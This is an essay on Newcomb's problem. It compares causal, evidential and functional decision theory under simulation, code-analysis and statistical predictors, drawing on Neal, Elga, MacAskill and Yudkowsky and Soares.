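Two-boxing is better by K if you are real, and one-boxing is better by M if you are the simulation. With credence 0.5 in each, a follower of CDT calculates the gain from one-boxing as

0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500 dollars

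The gain doesn't depend on what the other agent does, so you don't need to estimate that. The predictor's accuracy R doesn't appear in the sum either.

Under EDT, your choice is also evidence about the other agent's choice, and Neal puts the gain at 999,000 × R, nearly twice the CDT figure when R is close to 1. The CDT figure measures what one agent's choice causes, but two agents face the decision. If both take one box instead of two, the real agent gains 2 × 499,500 dollars.

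A follower of FDT takes one box too, because the same decision procedure runs in the simulation and in the real choice. Someone choosing the best policy in advance also takes one box. So if the simulation is faithful and Neal's assumptions hold, all the main approaches lead to one-boxing.

The credences don't have to be equal for CDT to give this answer. If your probability of being the simulation is s, one-boxing is better whenever s × M exceeds (1 − s) × K, which means s must be greater than K/(M + K), or 1/1,001. To resist the argument on this ground, a two-boxer has to be more than 99.9% sure of being real.

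The argument also bears on a story Nozick told in favour of two-boxing. He imagined a friend who can see into both boxes and would always want you to take both. Neal (2006) replies that the friend may not be there, if the predictor has simulated you but not the friend. A friend who is there and understands the situation would advise you to take one box. That seems right if the friend might also be simulated.

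### Why divide your belief equally?

The philosopher Adam Elga gives the best-known argument for an equal split in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, in a replica of his base, who is having exactly the same experiences. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false messages. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original.

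Dr. Evil's memory of being Dr. Evil doesn't prove that he is Dr. Evil. Elga argues this with the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car and knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. At one o'clock he remembers no earlier waking, but he knows he would remember none at two o'clock either, so he can't work out the time from memory. Likewise, you remember walking into the room with the boxes, but a faithful simulation would remember that too.

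Elga's general principle is about centred worlds. A centred world is a complete way the world might be, with one person and one time marked as "me, now". If two centred worlds belong to the same possible world, and the two marked people can't tell their situations apart, Elga says you should give them equal credence. He doesn't extend this to centred worlds in different possible worlds. Doing so would require you to give the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat as much credence as ordinary life. So you can use the principle to divide your belief if the predictor simulates you, but not to work out how likely the predictor is to simulate you.

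Elga argues for the principle with a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and affects nothing else. Al and the duplicate then wake, unable to tell which of them they are. Elga claims that the waking man's credence in heads should be 10% in each of these situations:

1. He has learned nothing more.
2. He supposes that he is Al.
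3. He supposes that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Write HA for the probability that the coin landed heads and he is Al, TD for the probability that it landed tails and he is the duplicate, and so on. Claims 2 and 3 give

HA / (HA + TA) = HA / (HA + TD)

so TA = TD. Since tails has a probability of 90%, each is 45%. Claim 2 then makes HA 5%, which leaves 5% for HD. The man therefore gives 50% to being Al and 50% to being the duplicate.

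The argument depends mostly on claim 3. To support it, Elga changes the story so that only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows only the supposition in claim 3. Elga says this person has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

That step looks circular, because insisting on 10% already assumes that the man should favour neither identity. If he thought himself three times as likely to be Al as to be the duplicate, he would treat waking as evidence for heads, and his credence in heads would rise to (0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25), or 25%.

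In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects to the principle more broadly. He thinks that it confuses risk, where you have definite odds, with uncertainty, where you don't, and that it can lead to incoherent views.

These are serious objections to Elga's principle, but they barely weaken the case for one-boxing, which needs only a credence above 1/1,001 that you are simulated. A critic could reject the equal split and still have no grounds for being nearly certain of being real. Thirding and halfing also both give 0.5 here, because you know the predictor runs exactly one simulation.

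If the predictor runs thousands of simulations, Elga's principle requires you to be almost certain that you are one of them. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) describes the general worry that, if a theory implies that most minds with your evidence live in simulations, the principle forces you either to reject the theory or to conclude that you are massively hallucinating. An agent facing the boxes might likewise wonder why a simulated agent should trust its memories of the predictor's record.

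Elga's partial answer is that Dr. Evil can trust his memories as an accurate account of what happened to Dr. Evil while doubting that it happened to *him*. A simulated agent can do the same, since its memories come from a scan of someone who did learn about the predictor. Neal sets aside a worse possibility, that there is no real participant and no money. This should make you less hopeful about the payoff, but it doesn't favour either act, because nobody's winnings would depend on what you did.

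### Does the simulation have your evidence?

You can be unsure whether you are the simulation only if the simulation might have the evidence you have now. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of you is conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism might think the simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves as you do but has no experiences. In that case, if you know you are having experiences, you can conclude that you are real. Neal thinks you should treat such a zombie like a predictor that uses categories, and take both boxes.

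The zombie will go through the same reasoning, say that it is having experiences and take both boxes, so the real agent will find the opaque box empty. A follower of CDT can regard this as the usual bad luck of two-boxers. The EDT and FDT arguments for one-boxing don't rely on the simulation having experiences, so followers of those theories would still take one box.

If Wolfgang's objection to Aaronson is right, a crude model of you may be enough to predict your choice. Such a model might have no experiences, even if functionalism is true. Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, doubted that people can base a choice on any part of their experience they like, since their computing power is limited. Aaronson replied that the predictor must reproduce everything the choice might depend on, and so must create another instance of you, at least at the moment of choosing.

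Wolfgang then pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether you knew and accepted it. It could forecast one-boxing without fully simulating you, and you would do better to take both boxes. This is a good objection to the claim that accurate prediction *always* requires a copy of you. Somebody who finds the argument convincing won't choose by counting letters, so they are easier to predict.

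But a follower of CDT doesn't need to be confident that the model is detailed enough to be conscious. Suppose you think there is only a 1% chance that it has your evidence. Splitting that 1% equally gives you a credence of 0.005 in being the simulation. One-boxing is then better by 0.005 × 1,000,000 − 0.995 × 1,000, or $4,005.

Physics may also limit how faithful a simulation can be. According to Neal, a perfect simulation would be possible in principle under classical physics but not under quantum physics, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. A good simulation might still be possible if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, says science hasn't settled whether quantum mechanics puts interesting limits on scanning, copying and predicting brains. Neal guesses that a predictor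 could in principle create a conscious being very like you, but that for some people this being would quite often choose differently.

Such differences would reduce the predictor's accuracy without weakening the CDT case, as long as the simulated agent still couldn't tell what it was. Errors made after the simulation do weaken it. Neal imagines a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If this happens 30% of the time, the simulated agent's choice changes the probability of a full box by only 0.4, and the advantage of one-boxing under CDT falls from $499,500 to $199,500.

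Copying would be easy if the participant were a computer program in an artificial environment. But Neal asks whether two identical runs of the program would produce two conscious beings or one. If there is only one, and its single choice happens on both machines, one-boxing causes a gain of the full $999,000. Neal leaves the question open and warns that the right choice for a program may not be the right choice for a human.

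### Does the simulation care about the real agent's money?

Even an agent that is sure of the equal split needs a reason to act on it. Dr. Evil has one, since he will suffer torture if he is the duplicate and refuses to surrender. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent gets nothing and presumably ceases to exist soon after choosing. If it cares only about its own fate, its choice makes no difference to anything it values. The CDT sum becomes

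0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 0 = −500 dollars

and a follower of CDT takes both boxes. Neal accepts this, and notes that EDT still recommends one box.

He thinks such indifference would be bizarre, though, because the simulated agent has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that it isn't the real one. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent. He says that who I am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no concern for their own future self.

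The comparison with a future self is not convincing. People usually care about their future selves because those selves will continue their lives. The real and simulated agents both continue the life of the person the predictor scanned, but the real agent doesn't continue the simulated agent's life. Decision theorists also usually take an agent's values as given and ask what it should do, so calling this kind of selfishness odd doesn't show what a selfish agent should choose.

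However, the simulated agent needs to care only slightly about the real one. If it values each dollar the real agent receives at more than a tenth of a cent, the possible gain of M outweighs the possible loss of K. Neal's 2006 paper also suggests that no sympathy is needed if you had always planned to give the money to a good cause, because you want the cause to receive it whether you are real or simulated. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the theory may fail at its assumption that the simulated agent cares about the real one, but adds that anyone designing an agent would want to build in such concern.

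### False statements and distinguishing signs

The simulated agent hears that the predictor has already filled the boxes or left them empty, which isn't yet true. If you might be that agent, you can't be certain of the rules of the problem. Neal agrees that this could count as violating the standard conditions, under which participants know how the game works. He thinks anyone who insists on those conditions should conclude that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

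The predictor could avoid the falsehood by telling both agents, "Either you are a simulation whose choice I will use, or you are real and I have already made my forecast." This is true for both, and it leaves the payoffs unchanged for anyone who cares only about the real agent's money, so the argument doesn't need the false statement.

One of Aaronson's readers raised the related worry that a box in a simulated world has no fixed contents, because the predictor can always wait until you have chosen and then decide what was in it. Aaronson replied that your aim is still to maximise the earnings of the real you, whose boxes obey ordinary physical laws. If that is your aim, money in a simulated box is worth nothing to you.

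Something in the room might also reveal which agent you are. Suppose the real room has a notice saying "You are real" and the simulated room has one saying "You are the simulation". A simulated follower of CDT who wants to help the real agent takes one box, and the real one then takes both and leaves with 1,001,000 dollars. That makes the forecast wrong, so an accurate predictor has to prevent it. It can put the same notice in both rooms, but then neither agent learns anything from reading it.

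The predictor may not be able to copy everything, such as a message that reaches the real room after the simulation has finished, so Neal requires that the room be isolated from the outside world. If you did receive a sign that no simulation could contain, CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. The best policy to adopt in advance would be to take both boxes if you saw the sign and one box otherwise, provided that the predictor had simulated only the situation without the sign. An EDT follower who saw the sign would have to judge how much evidence their choice gave about what the simulation chose without it.

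### Does this rescue causal decision theory?

Some one-boxers think that CDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem and that doubt about who you are can't repair it in general. Their best example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies. Two identical programs in identical rooms can each send the other a million dollars or keep 1,000 dollars, and each wants money only for itself. Under CDT, keeping the 1,000 is better whatever the other copy does, so both keep it, though both would get a million if they both sent the money. Being unsure which copy you are doesn't help, because sending the money never benefits the sender. The copies might also wear hats of different colours, which would remove any doubt about which one they are.

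Neal thinks that CDT gives the right advice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for the other to receive a million dollars, and each can cancel that payment to take a thousand. He compares this with the impersonal Newcomb problem, because Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts the choice of any other embezzler of her type. This answer is reasonable for two people from the same population, but it doesn't fit exact copies, because each copy's choice matches the other's in particular. A defender of CDT has to either accept that both copies should take the thousand or say that they should care about each other.

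The simulation argument also gives a follower of CDT no reason to take one box when the predictor uses some other method, and it may not be why people take one box. Someone who had played many practice rounds with toy money, and had found the box full every time they took it alone, might take one box for real money without wondering whether they were a simulation.

Neal makes a narrower claim in a comment on the student's post. He says that you needn't treat the two choices as mysteriously entangled and can instead think of the real and simulated agents as two people making two decisions. He compares not knowing which one you are to knowing that you descend from a famous person but not whether you are the grandchild or great-grandchild. Such ignorance causes no trouble for CDT elsewhere, and he sees no reason why it should here. This is a good defence of the calculation for a predictor that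 simulates you, but it doesn't help resolve the dispute over exact copies.

### Several unreliable simulations

If one simulation isn't reliable enough, the predictor might run several and go by the majority. Neal shows that you may then do best to choose at random, with a high probability of taking one box. Nozick's rule against coin-tossing would forbid this, but Neal sees no good reason for the rule. He compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

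Suppose that the predictor runs three simulations, and that each of them and the real agent independently takes one box with probability p. The box is full if at least two simulations take one box. The probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³, so the real agent's expected payoff is

M(3p² − 2p³) + K(1 − p)

The expected payoff is highest where its slope, 6Mp(1 − p) − K, is zero. With the usual prizes, p(1 − p) must equal 1/6,000, which makes p about 1 − 1/6,000, or 0.99983. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than you would get by always taking one box.

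With only one simulation, the expected payoff is Mp + K(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking one box, M is the million and K is the thousand. This is highest when p is 1, because any chance that the simulation takes both boxes is an equal chance of losing the million. With three simulations, two that take one box can outvote one that takes both, so a very small chance of two-boxing barely raises the risk of losing the million and occasionally earns the real agent an extra thousand. Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must always make the same choice.

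The agents themselves can reach the same answer. Your probability of being the real agent is now 1/4, in which case one-boxing loses K. With probability 3/4 you are one of the simulations, and your choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So the expected gain from one-boxing is

−(1/4)K + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × M

This is zero at the same value of p. If p were slightly lower, the gain would be positive and you would want to raise p, and if p were slightly higher, you would want to lower it.

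Suppose you follow CDT and are certain that every other copy will take both boxes. Then p is 0 and the gain from one-boxing is −250 dollars, because you can't change the majority by yourself, so you take both boxes as well. If all the copies reason like this, the real agent gets only 1,000 dollars. A follower of CDT needs to start with p above about 1/6,000 for one-boxing to have a positive expected gain. Someone who chooses a policy in advance, or follows FDT, avoids this problem by setting p for all four agents at once.

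## What should you choose if the predictor analyses your source code without running it?

A predictor can sometimes work out what a program will do without running it. Suppose a program adds up every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000,000, then takes one box if the total is even and both if it is odd. Running it takes about a billion additions. But the numbers from 1 to n always add up to n(n + 1)/2, so the total is 500,000,000,500,000,000, which is even. A predictor that recognises the sum in the source code can use this formula to forecast one-boxing in a few seconds.

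The predictor can also try to prove, from the program's text and some axioms, that the program takes one box or that it takes both. The proof can be far shorter than the run. For example, if a program deliberates for exactly a year and then takes both boxes whatever it has concluded, the predictor needs to read little more than the last line.

Neither method creates a simulated person who faces the choice, so the argument that you might be the simulation doesn't obviously apply. Someone who follows CDT and is sure they are real therefore takes both boxes. EDT still favours one-boxing, because your choice is strong evidence of what the predictor forecast. FDT also favours one-boxing, but its reason doesn't depend on evidence or on doubt about whether you are real.

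### A predictor and an agent that search for proofs

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a LessWrong post by orthonormal, describes a predictor and an agent that both search for proofs, but in different formal systems. The predictor uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of basic axioms about whole numbers. The agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA proves only true statements.

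```
predictor:
    go through the proofs in PA one by one
    if one shows that the agent takes one box: fill the opaque box and stop
    if one shows that the agent takes both: leave the box empty and stop
    if no proof shows either: leave the box empty

agent:
    for each payoff in this order: 1,001,000; 1,000,000; 1,000; 0
        go through all ZFC proofs up to length N
        if one shows that an act leads to this payoff: do that act and stop
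    if no proof turns up: take both boxes
```

The agent can quickly prove that its taking one box is equivalent to PA proving that it does. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, then it does, because PA proves only truths. If the agent takes one box, then PA can prove it, because the agent's search is finite and PA can prove each step of any finite computation. So if the agent takes one box, the predictor finds a proof and fills the box. This gives the agent its proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000.

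The agent first looks for a proof that some choice leads to $1,001,000, but it won't find one if ZFC is consistent. If it found a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, it would take both. ZFC could then prove that the predictor had left the box empty and that the agent got only $1,000, which is a contradiction. So, if N is large enough, the agent moves on to the next payoff, takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

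In this model, the proof guaranteed to exist is a transcript of the agent's run, which is much like a simulation. Analysing a program is therefore less distinct from running it than it sounds, although the predictor may find a shorter proof first.

### Why functional decision theory favours one box

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, advise you to treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators of different designs on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both displays depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. A coincidence, such as both calculators being pink, doesn't count, because buying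 a green one in place of the first would not have changed the colour of the second.

Like the second calculator, a predictor that analyses your code works out the answer to the question you are deciding, perhaps by a quite different method. Under FDT, when you imagine your procedure producing the answer "one box", you should therefore also imagine the forecast changing to match, as far as the analysis is accurate. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

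EDT gives the same figures but disagrees with FDT about the smoking lesion. The lesion doesn't work out what Susan will decide, so under FDT she should assume the same risk of cancer whether she smokes or not, and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by imagining that a follower of CDT can make two binding commitments in advance. One, to take one box, takes effect before the forecast. The other, to refuse to smoke, takes effect before the cancer spreads. The follower would gladly make the first and reject the second. This shows that predictors and lesions differ in a way that matters even under CDT. It doesn't show that one-boxing is right without a commitment, because a follower of CDT can reply that the commitment causes the forecast and the later choice does not.

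In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend the same theory, on which separate implementations of one function agree for logical rather than causal reasons. Sjölander complains that they give no formal motivation for saying that EDT gets Newcomb's problem right and CDT gets it wrong. The complaint is fair, since followers of CDT and FDT disagree about what counts as doing well in this problem.

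Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* how this reasoning differs from the simulation argument. An agent who might be simulated influences the forecast if it is the simulation and the actual choice if it is the real agent, but never both. Under theories like FDT, it influences both at once. With a perfect analysis of the code, one-boxing is therefore better by $999,000 under FDT, twice the CDT figure for one faithful simulation, because the agent gains the million and loses the thousand in the same imagined case.

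This requires FDT to consider logically impossible hypotheses. If your procedure in fact outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, so the alternative is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such hypotheses, and they call this the theory's main drawback. They consider the problem technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though it may be a necessary truth. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, so the comparison helps an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own choice much more than one that has proved what it will do.

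### MacAskill's objection

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) criticises FDT using the distinction between a predictor that works out your procedure's answer and one that only tracks something correlated with it. In its example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT treats this as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

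Several people who commented on his essay thought this advice was correct. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, said the right choice depends on whether the predictor uses features you can control. Neal reaches the same verdict about statistical predictors without using FDT. MacAskill answers that the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He seems right about the intuition, since most of Shafir and Tversky's participants took one box when faced with a supposedly statistical predictor. So defenders of FDT can't count everyone who would take one box as a supporter, but the theory's advice in the Scottish case may still be good.

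MacAskill next argues that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. Suppose that some physical condition makes people inclined to take one box and separately causes money to be put in the box. Under FDT, this condition is like the lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that somebody examines the condition, infers that you will take one box and puts the money in. If this person counts as a predictor, FDT recommends taking one box. If we vary the case gradually, so that the person understands less and less of what the condition implies, a tiny change must reverse FDT's advice at some point.

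The MIRI employee doubted that the advice changes at all in this example, because the condition comes before your decision in both versions. He also thought that sudden changes were harmless. If one hotel's price gradually rises above another's, you switch hotels. Abram Demski, who defends FDT, made a similar point about CDT, whose advice can flip when a small shift in probability makes one causal story slightly more likely than another.

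The hotel comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. When you switch hotels, the two prices are almost equal, so little depends on exactly where you switch. In MacAskill's series, the value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing would jump from −$1,000 to $979,000 if the predictor were 99% accurate. To avoid this, a defender of FDT has to say that dependence comes in degrees, or that your confidence in it should change gradually along the series.

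Demski gives an example of partial dependence. Suppose you are Scottish, and a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots read as children helps to explain your choice. If you had reached a different conclusion, those Scots might have too. The predictor's figures for Scots would then shift a little, though perhaps not enough to change its forecast.

### Are the predictor and the agent computing the same thing?

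MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It gives the negative of every answer if the sign means what it means here, but it does ordinary arithmetic if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines settles which description is right. Whether the predictor computed your procedure, and what FDT recommends, could then depend on which interpretation we choose. Under some interpretation, he adds, your algorithm might even match part of the US economy, so FDT would have you imagine the economy changing with your choice.

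*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) replaces sameness with equivalence under relabelling. Two processes are equivalent if you can translate the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other so that they always agree. The two calculators are equivalent because you only have to add or remove minus signs. Two sorting programs written in quite different ways are also equivalent, and a predictor would be equivalent to you if its analysis of your code always reached your answer. The agent starts with the choice that CDT recommends and departs from it only if it finds a probable equivalence that it can use to get a better result. Nobody has found a usable equivalence between a brain and the US economy, so the agent can ignore that possibility.

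This is a sensible rule for acting, but relabelling alone isn't enough to determine when it applies, because you could also relabel one gene variant "one box" and the other "both boxes". The post rules out the gene because nobody has seen a gene change with a person's decision, which brings back the question of what would happen if you decided differently. With a program, a programmer can at least test this by editing the code to make the other choice, giving it to the predictor again and seeing whether the forecast changes. Changing someone's opinions about Newcomb's problem wouldn't change their genes.

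Game theorists have made some progress on a related problem, in which programs read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. According to the same post, early approaches required the programs to have identical code, but in 2014 Barasz and colleagues designed agents that could also cooperate with programs written differently.

Demski agrees that MacAskill has identified a big challenge, but thinks we already need facts about which computation a system is running, to say which systems are conscious and to handle uncertainty about who we are. If he is right, the objection also threatens the simulation argument, which depends on whether the predictor's machine is running *you*. The dispute is still open. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends FDT's advice, but reports that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog has argued that nobody could properly define what would follow if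 a procedure's output were different. The post leaves this point to people who know the research better.

### If you don't know whether the predictor analysed you

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine programmers who know an artificial agent well enough to forecast its choices with 90% accuracy. Suppose such programmers fill the boxes, and the agent doesn't know whether they analysed its code or merely looked up how programs from the same company usually choose.

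Let c be the agent's probability that they analysed its code. If they did, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.1 to 0.9, as FDT counts it. If they only looked up other programs, and none of those shares the agent's procedure, its choice makes no difference to the box. The expected gain from one-boxing under FDT is therefore

c × 0.8 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 dollars

This is positive if c is greater than 1/800. At c = 0.01, the gain is $7,000. For any accuracy R above one half, the threshold for c is K/((2R − 1)M).

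So a follower of FDT can choose without settling MacAskill's question. They can treat it as another uncertainty, and a small probability that the predictor computes their procedure is enough to favour one-boxing. This also removes the leap in his series of cases, because c can fall gradually from one case to the next. This approach doesn't help someone who agrees with MacAskill that there is no fact to be unsure about.

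A follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever c is, while a follower of EDT takes one box in either case, as long as the choice remains good enough evidence about the forecast.

### When the agent can calculate the forecast

More computing power can make an agent do worse. In a problem called *agent simulates predictor*, the agent can carry out the predictor's analysis and learn the forecast before choosing. The agent then knows what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes seems to be worth an extra thousand dollars whatever the forecast was. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without following every step, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

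In orthonormal's post, this happens when the agent and the predictor swap formal systems. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches PA without limit. Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can work through all of it. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If the forecast is two-boxing, it proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. Although the predictor has less computing power, its stronger axioms let it prove quickly that the agent will take both boxes. The agent therefore gets $1,000, compared with $1,000,000 in the first version.

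A commenter on the post noted that this agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent could prove that one-boxing leads to nothing, but couldn't prove that it leads to a million.

Demski concedes that some simple formal versions of FDT fail on this problem. One remedy is to choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and to treat the forecast you calculate as an observation. If your policy is to take only the second box even after calculating that it is full, the predictor can foresee this and fill it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer formulating FDT in terms of policies. They also recommend one-boxing when both boxes are transparent and full, if the predictor fills the second only for people who would leave the thousand dollars behind. CDT and EDT recommend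 taking the thousand in that case, so their followers almost always find the second box empty.

FDT requires an agent to follow its policy even after it learns what the boxes contain, and MacAskill attacks this requirement with an example. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs 100 dollars. Taking Left will burn you to death, because the predictor forecast that you would take Right and put a bomb in Left. If it had forecast Left, there would be no bomb. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion forecasts. FDT recommends taking Left, because someone who always takes Left will almost never face a bomb and will save 100 dollars.

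Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who complains after losing a bet at excellent odds. The comparison explains why taking Left is part of a good policy. But the gambler has nothing left to decide, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right and live. Anyone who would take Right for this reason should also take both boxes after calculating that the opaque box is full, and accept that a good predictor will usually leave that box empty for someone who chooses this way.

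### An agent that does the opposite

An agent that always takes both boxes after calculating the forecast is at least predictable. A contrary agent is harder to predict:

```
contrary agent:
    run the predictor's analysis of this program
    if the predictor fills the box: take both boxes
    if the predictor leaves it empty: take one box
```

No method can correctly forecast every program's choice if the programs can run the method themselves and act on the result. The LessWrong catalogue describes the same difficulty for brain scanners. The predictor must sometimes make a mistake or give no forecast unless the agent lacks something it needs to repeat the calculation, such as the predictor's method, some of its data or enough computing power to finish in time.

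Being contrary doesn't make the agent rich, however. Suppose the predictor forecasts only what it can prove and leaves the box empty when it can prove nothing. If it proved that the contrary agent takes one box, it would fill the box, and the agent would take both. If it proved that the agent takes both, it would leave the box empty, and the agent would take one. Either proof would be false, so a predictor with sound axioms finds neither. It therefore leaves the box empty, and the contrary agent takes only that box and gets nothing.

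## How do beliefs about several possible methods combine into one choice?

Neal advises you to take both boxes if the predictor uses statistics and one box if it simulates you. He sets aside the case where you suspect a simulation but aren't sure. Most people facing a predictor would be in that position, and they can't follow both pieces of advice. They need to work out how much each possible method matters to the choice and weight that by the method's probability.

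### The rule

Let c be your credence in a particular method. Let f be the probability that the box is full if the predictor uses this method and you take both boxes. One-boxing changes that probability to f + d, where d is the dependence of the contents on your choice. Writing Σ for the sum over all the methods you consider possible, the expected payoffs are

one-boxing: M × Σ c(f + d)

two-boxing: M × Σ cf + K

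Subtracting the second from the first gives

lead of one-boxing = M × Σ cd − K

Taking one box is therefore the better choice when Σ cd exceeds K/M, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. The f terms cancel, so you don't need to know how often the predictor fills the opaque box for people who take both boxes. The rule assumes that your choice is not evidence about which method the predictor uses.

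Followers of all the theories can use this rule but disagree about d. Under EDT, d is R − (1 − R), or 2R − 1, whatever the method. Under FDT, d is 2R − 1 if the predictor runs or analyses your decision procedure to work out its result, and zero if the predictor uses statistics about people who don't share that procedure. Under CDT, d is zero for all these methods if you are sure you are the real agent. If you think you might be a simulated agent who wants the real agent to get the money, d is positive for simulation only.

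| | Statistics | Code analysis | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 2R − 1 | 2R − 1 | 2R − 1 |
| FDT | 0 | 2R − 1 | 2R − 1 |
| CDT with self-locating belief | 0 | 0 | 2R − 1 |
| Plain CDT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row don't apply to every conceivable method. If a trickster fills the box after watching you choose, your choice causes the contents, so d is 1 under every theory. A follower of plain CDT who assigns this possibility a probability above 0.1% should also take one box.

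### An example

Suppose you think that the predictor probably uses statistics (70%, with R = 0.7), but that it may analyse your source code (20%, with R = 0.95) or simulate you (10%, with R = 0.99). Under EDT, d is 0.4 for statistics, 0.9 for code analysis and 0.98 for simulation. The weighted sum is

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.558

and one-boxing leads by 558,000 − 1,000, or 557,000 dollars. Under FDT the statistical term disappears. The sum falls to 0.278 and the lead to 277,000 dollars.

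Under CDT with self-locating belief, only the simulation term is left, and 0.098 is still far above 0.001. To find the size of the lead, you also need your credence in being the simulated agent. The thirding rule, explained below, puts it at 1/11, so one-boxing leads by

(1/11) × 980,000 − (10/11) × 1,000 = 88,182 dollars

This assumes that the simulation's 1% error rate comes from mistakes in filling the box, like the ones Neal's careless assistant makes. If the errors instead come from the simulated agent choosing differently from the real one, the lead is 90,000 dollars. A follower of plain CDT still loses 1,000 dollars by one-boxing.

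Now suppose you are much more sceptical. You give simulation only 0.05% and statistics the other 99.95%, with the same accuracies as before.

| | Lead of one-boxing, first set of beliefs | Lead of one-boxing, sceptical beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 557,000 | 399,290 |
| FDT | 277,000 | −510 |
| CDT with self-locating belief (thirding) | 88,182 | −510 |
| Plain CDT | −1,000 | −1,000 |

FDT and CDT with self-locating belief now both favour two-boxing, because the sum is 0.00049, about half of what one-boxing requires. Both would favour one-boxing again if your credence in simulation rose above about 0.102%.

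A follower of EDT hardly needs to think about methods. With the first set of beliefs, the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.779, and 2 × 0.779 − 1 is again 0.558. The method matters under EDT only if it affects whether the accuracy applies to you. If you know your category and how its members choose, d is also zero for statistics under EDT, and the EDT figures match the FDT ones, including the loss of 510 dollars.

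The choice depends on the size of the prizes as well as the credences. If M were ten times K, the sum would have to exceed 0.1. With the first set of beliefs, one-boxing would still be better under EDT and FDT, but a follower of CDT who uses thirding would take both boxes, since 0.098 is just below that threshold. The threshold is low in the usual problem because the prize is a million dollars, and an agent offered a smaller prize would need firmer beliefs about the method.

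### Thirding and halfing

Elga's principle of equal credence applies only to agents in the same possible world. If you are unsure whether the predictor simulates anyone, you also have to compare worlds that contain different numbers of agents, and philosophers disagree about how to do this.

The usual example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes as follows. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. After each waking they erase her memory of it, so she can't tell which waking this is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

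Halfers answer 1/2 because that was Beauty's credence on Sunday, and she has learned nothing since, as she always knew she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3 because only a third of her wakings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times.

"Halfer" and "thirder" refer to two general methods, and the fractions vary from case to case. A halfer keeps the probability of each possible world unchanged and divides it among the agents in that world. A thirder multiplies the probability of each world by the number of agents in it, then rescales the results to sum to one.

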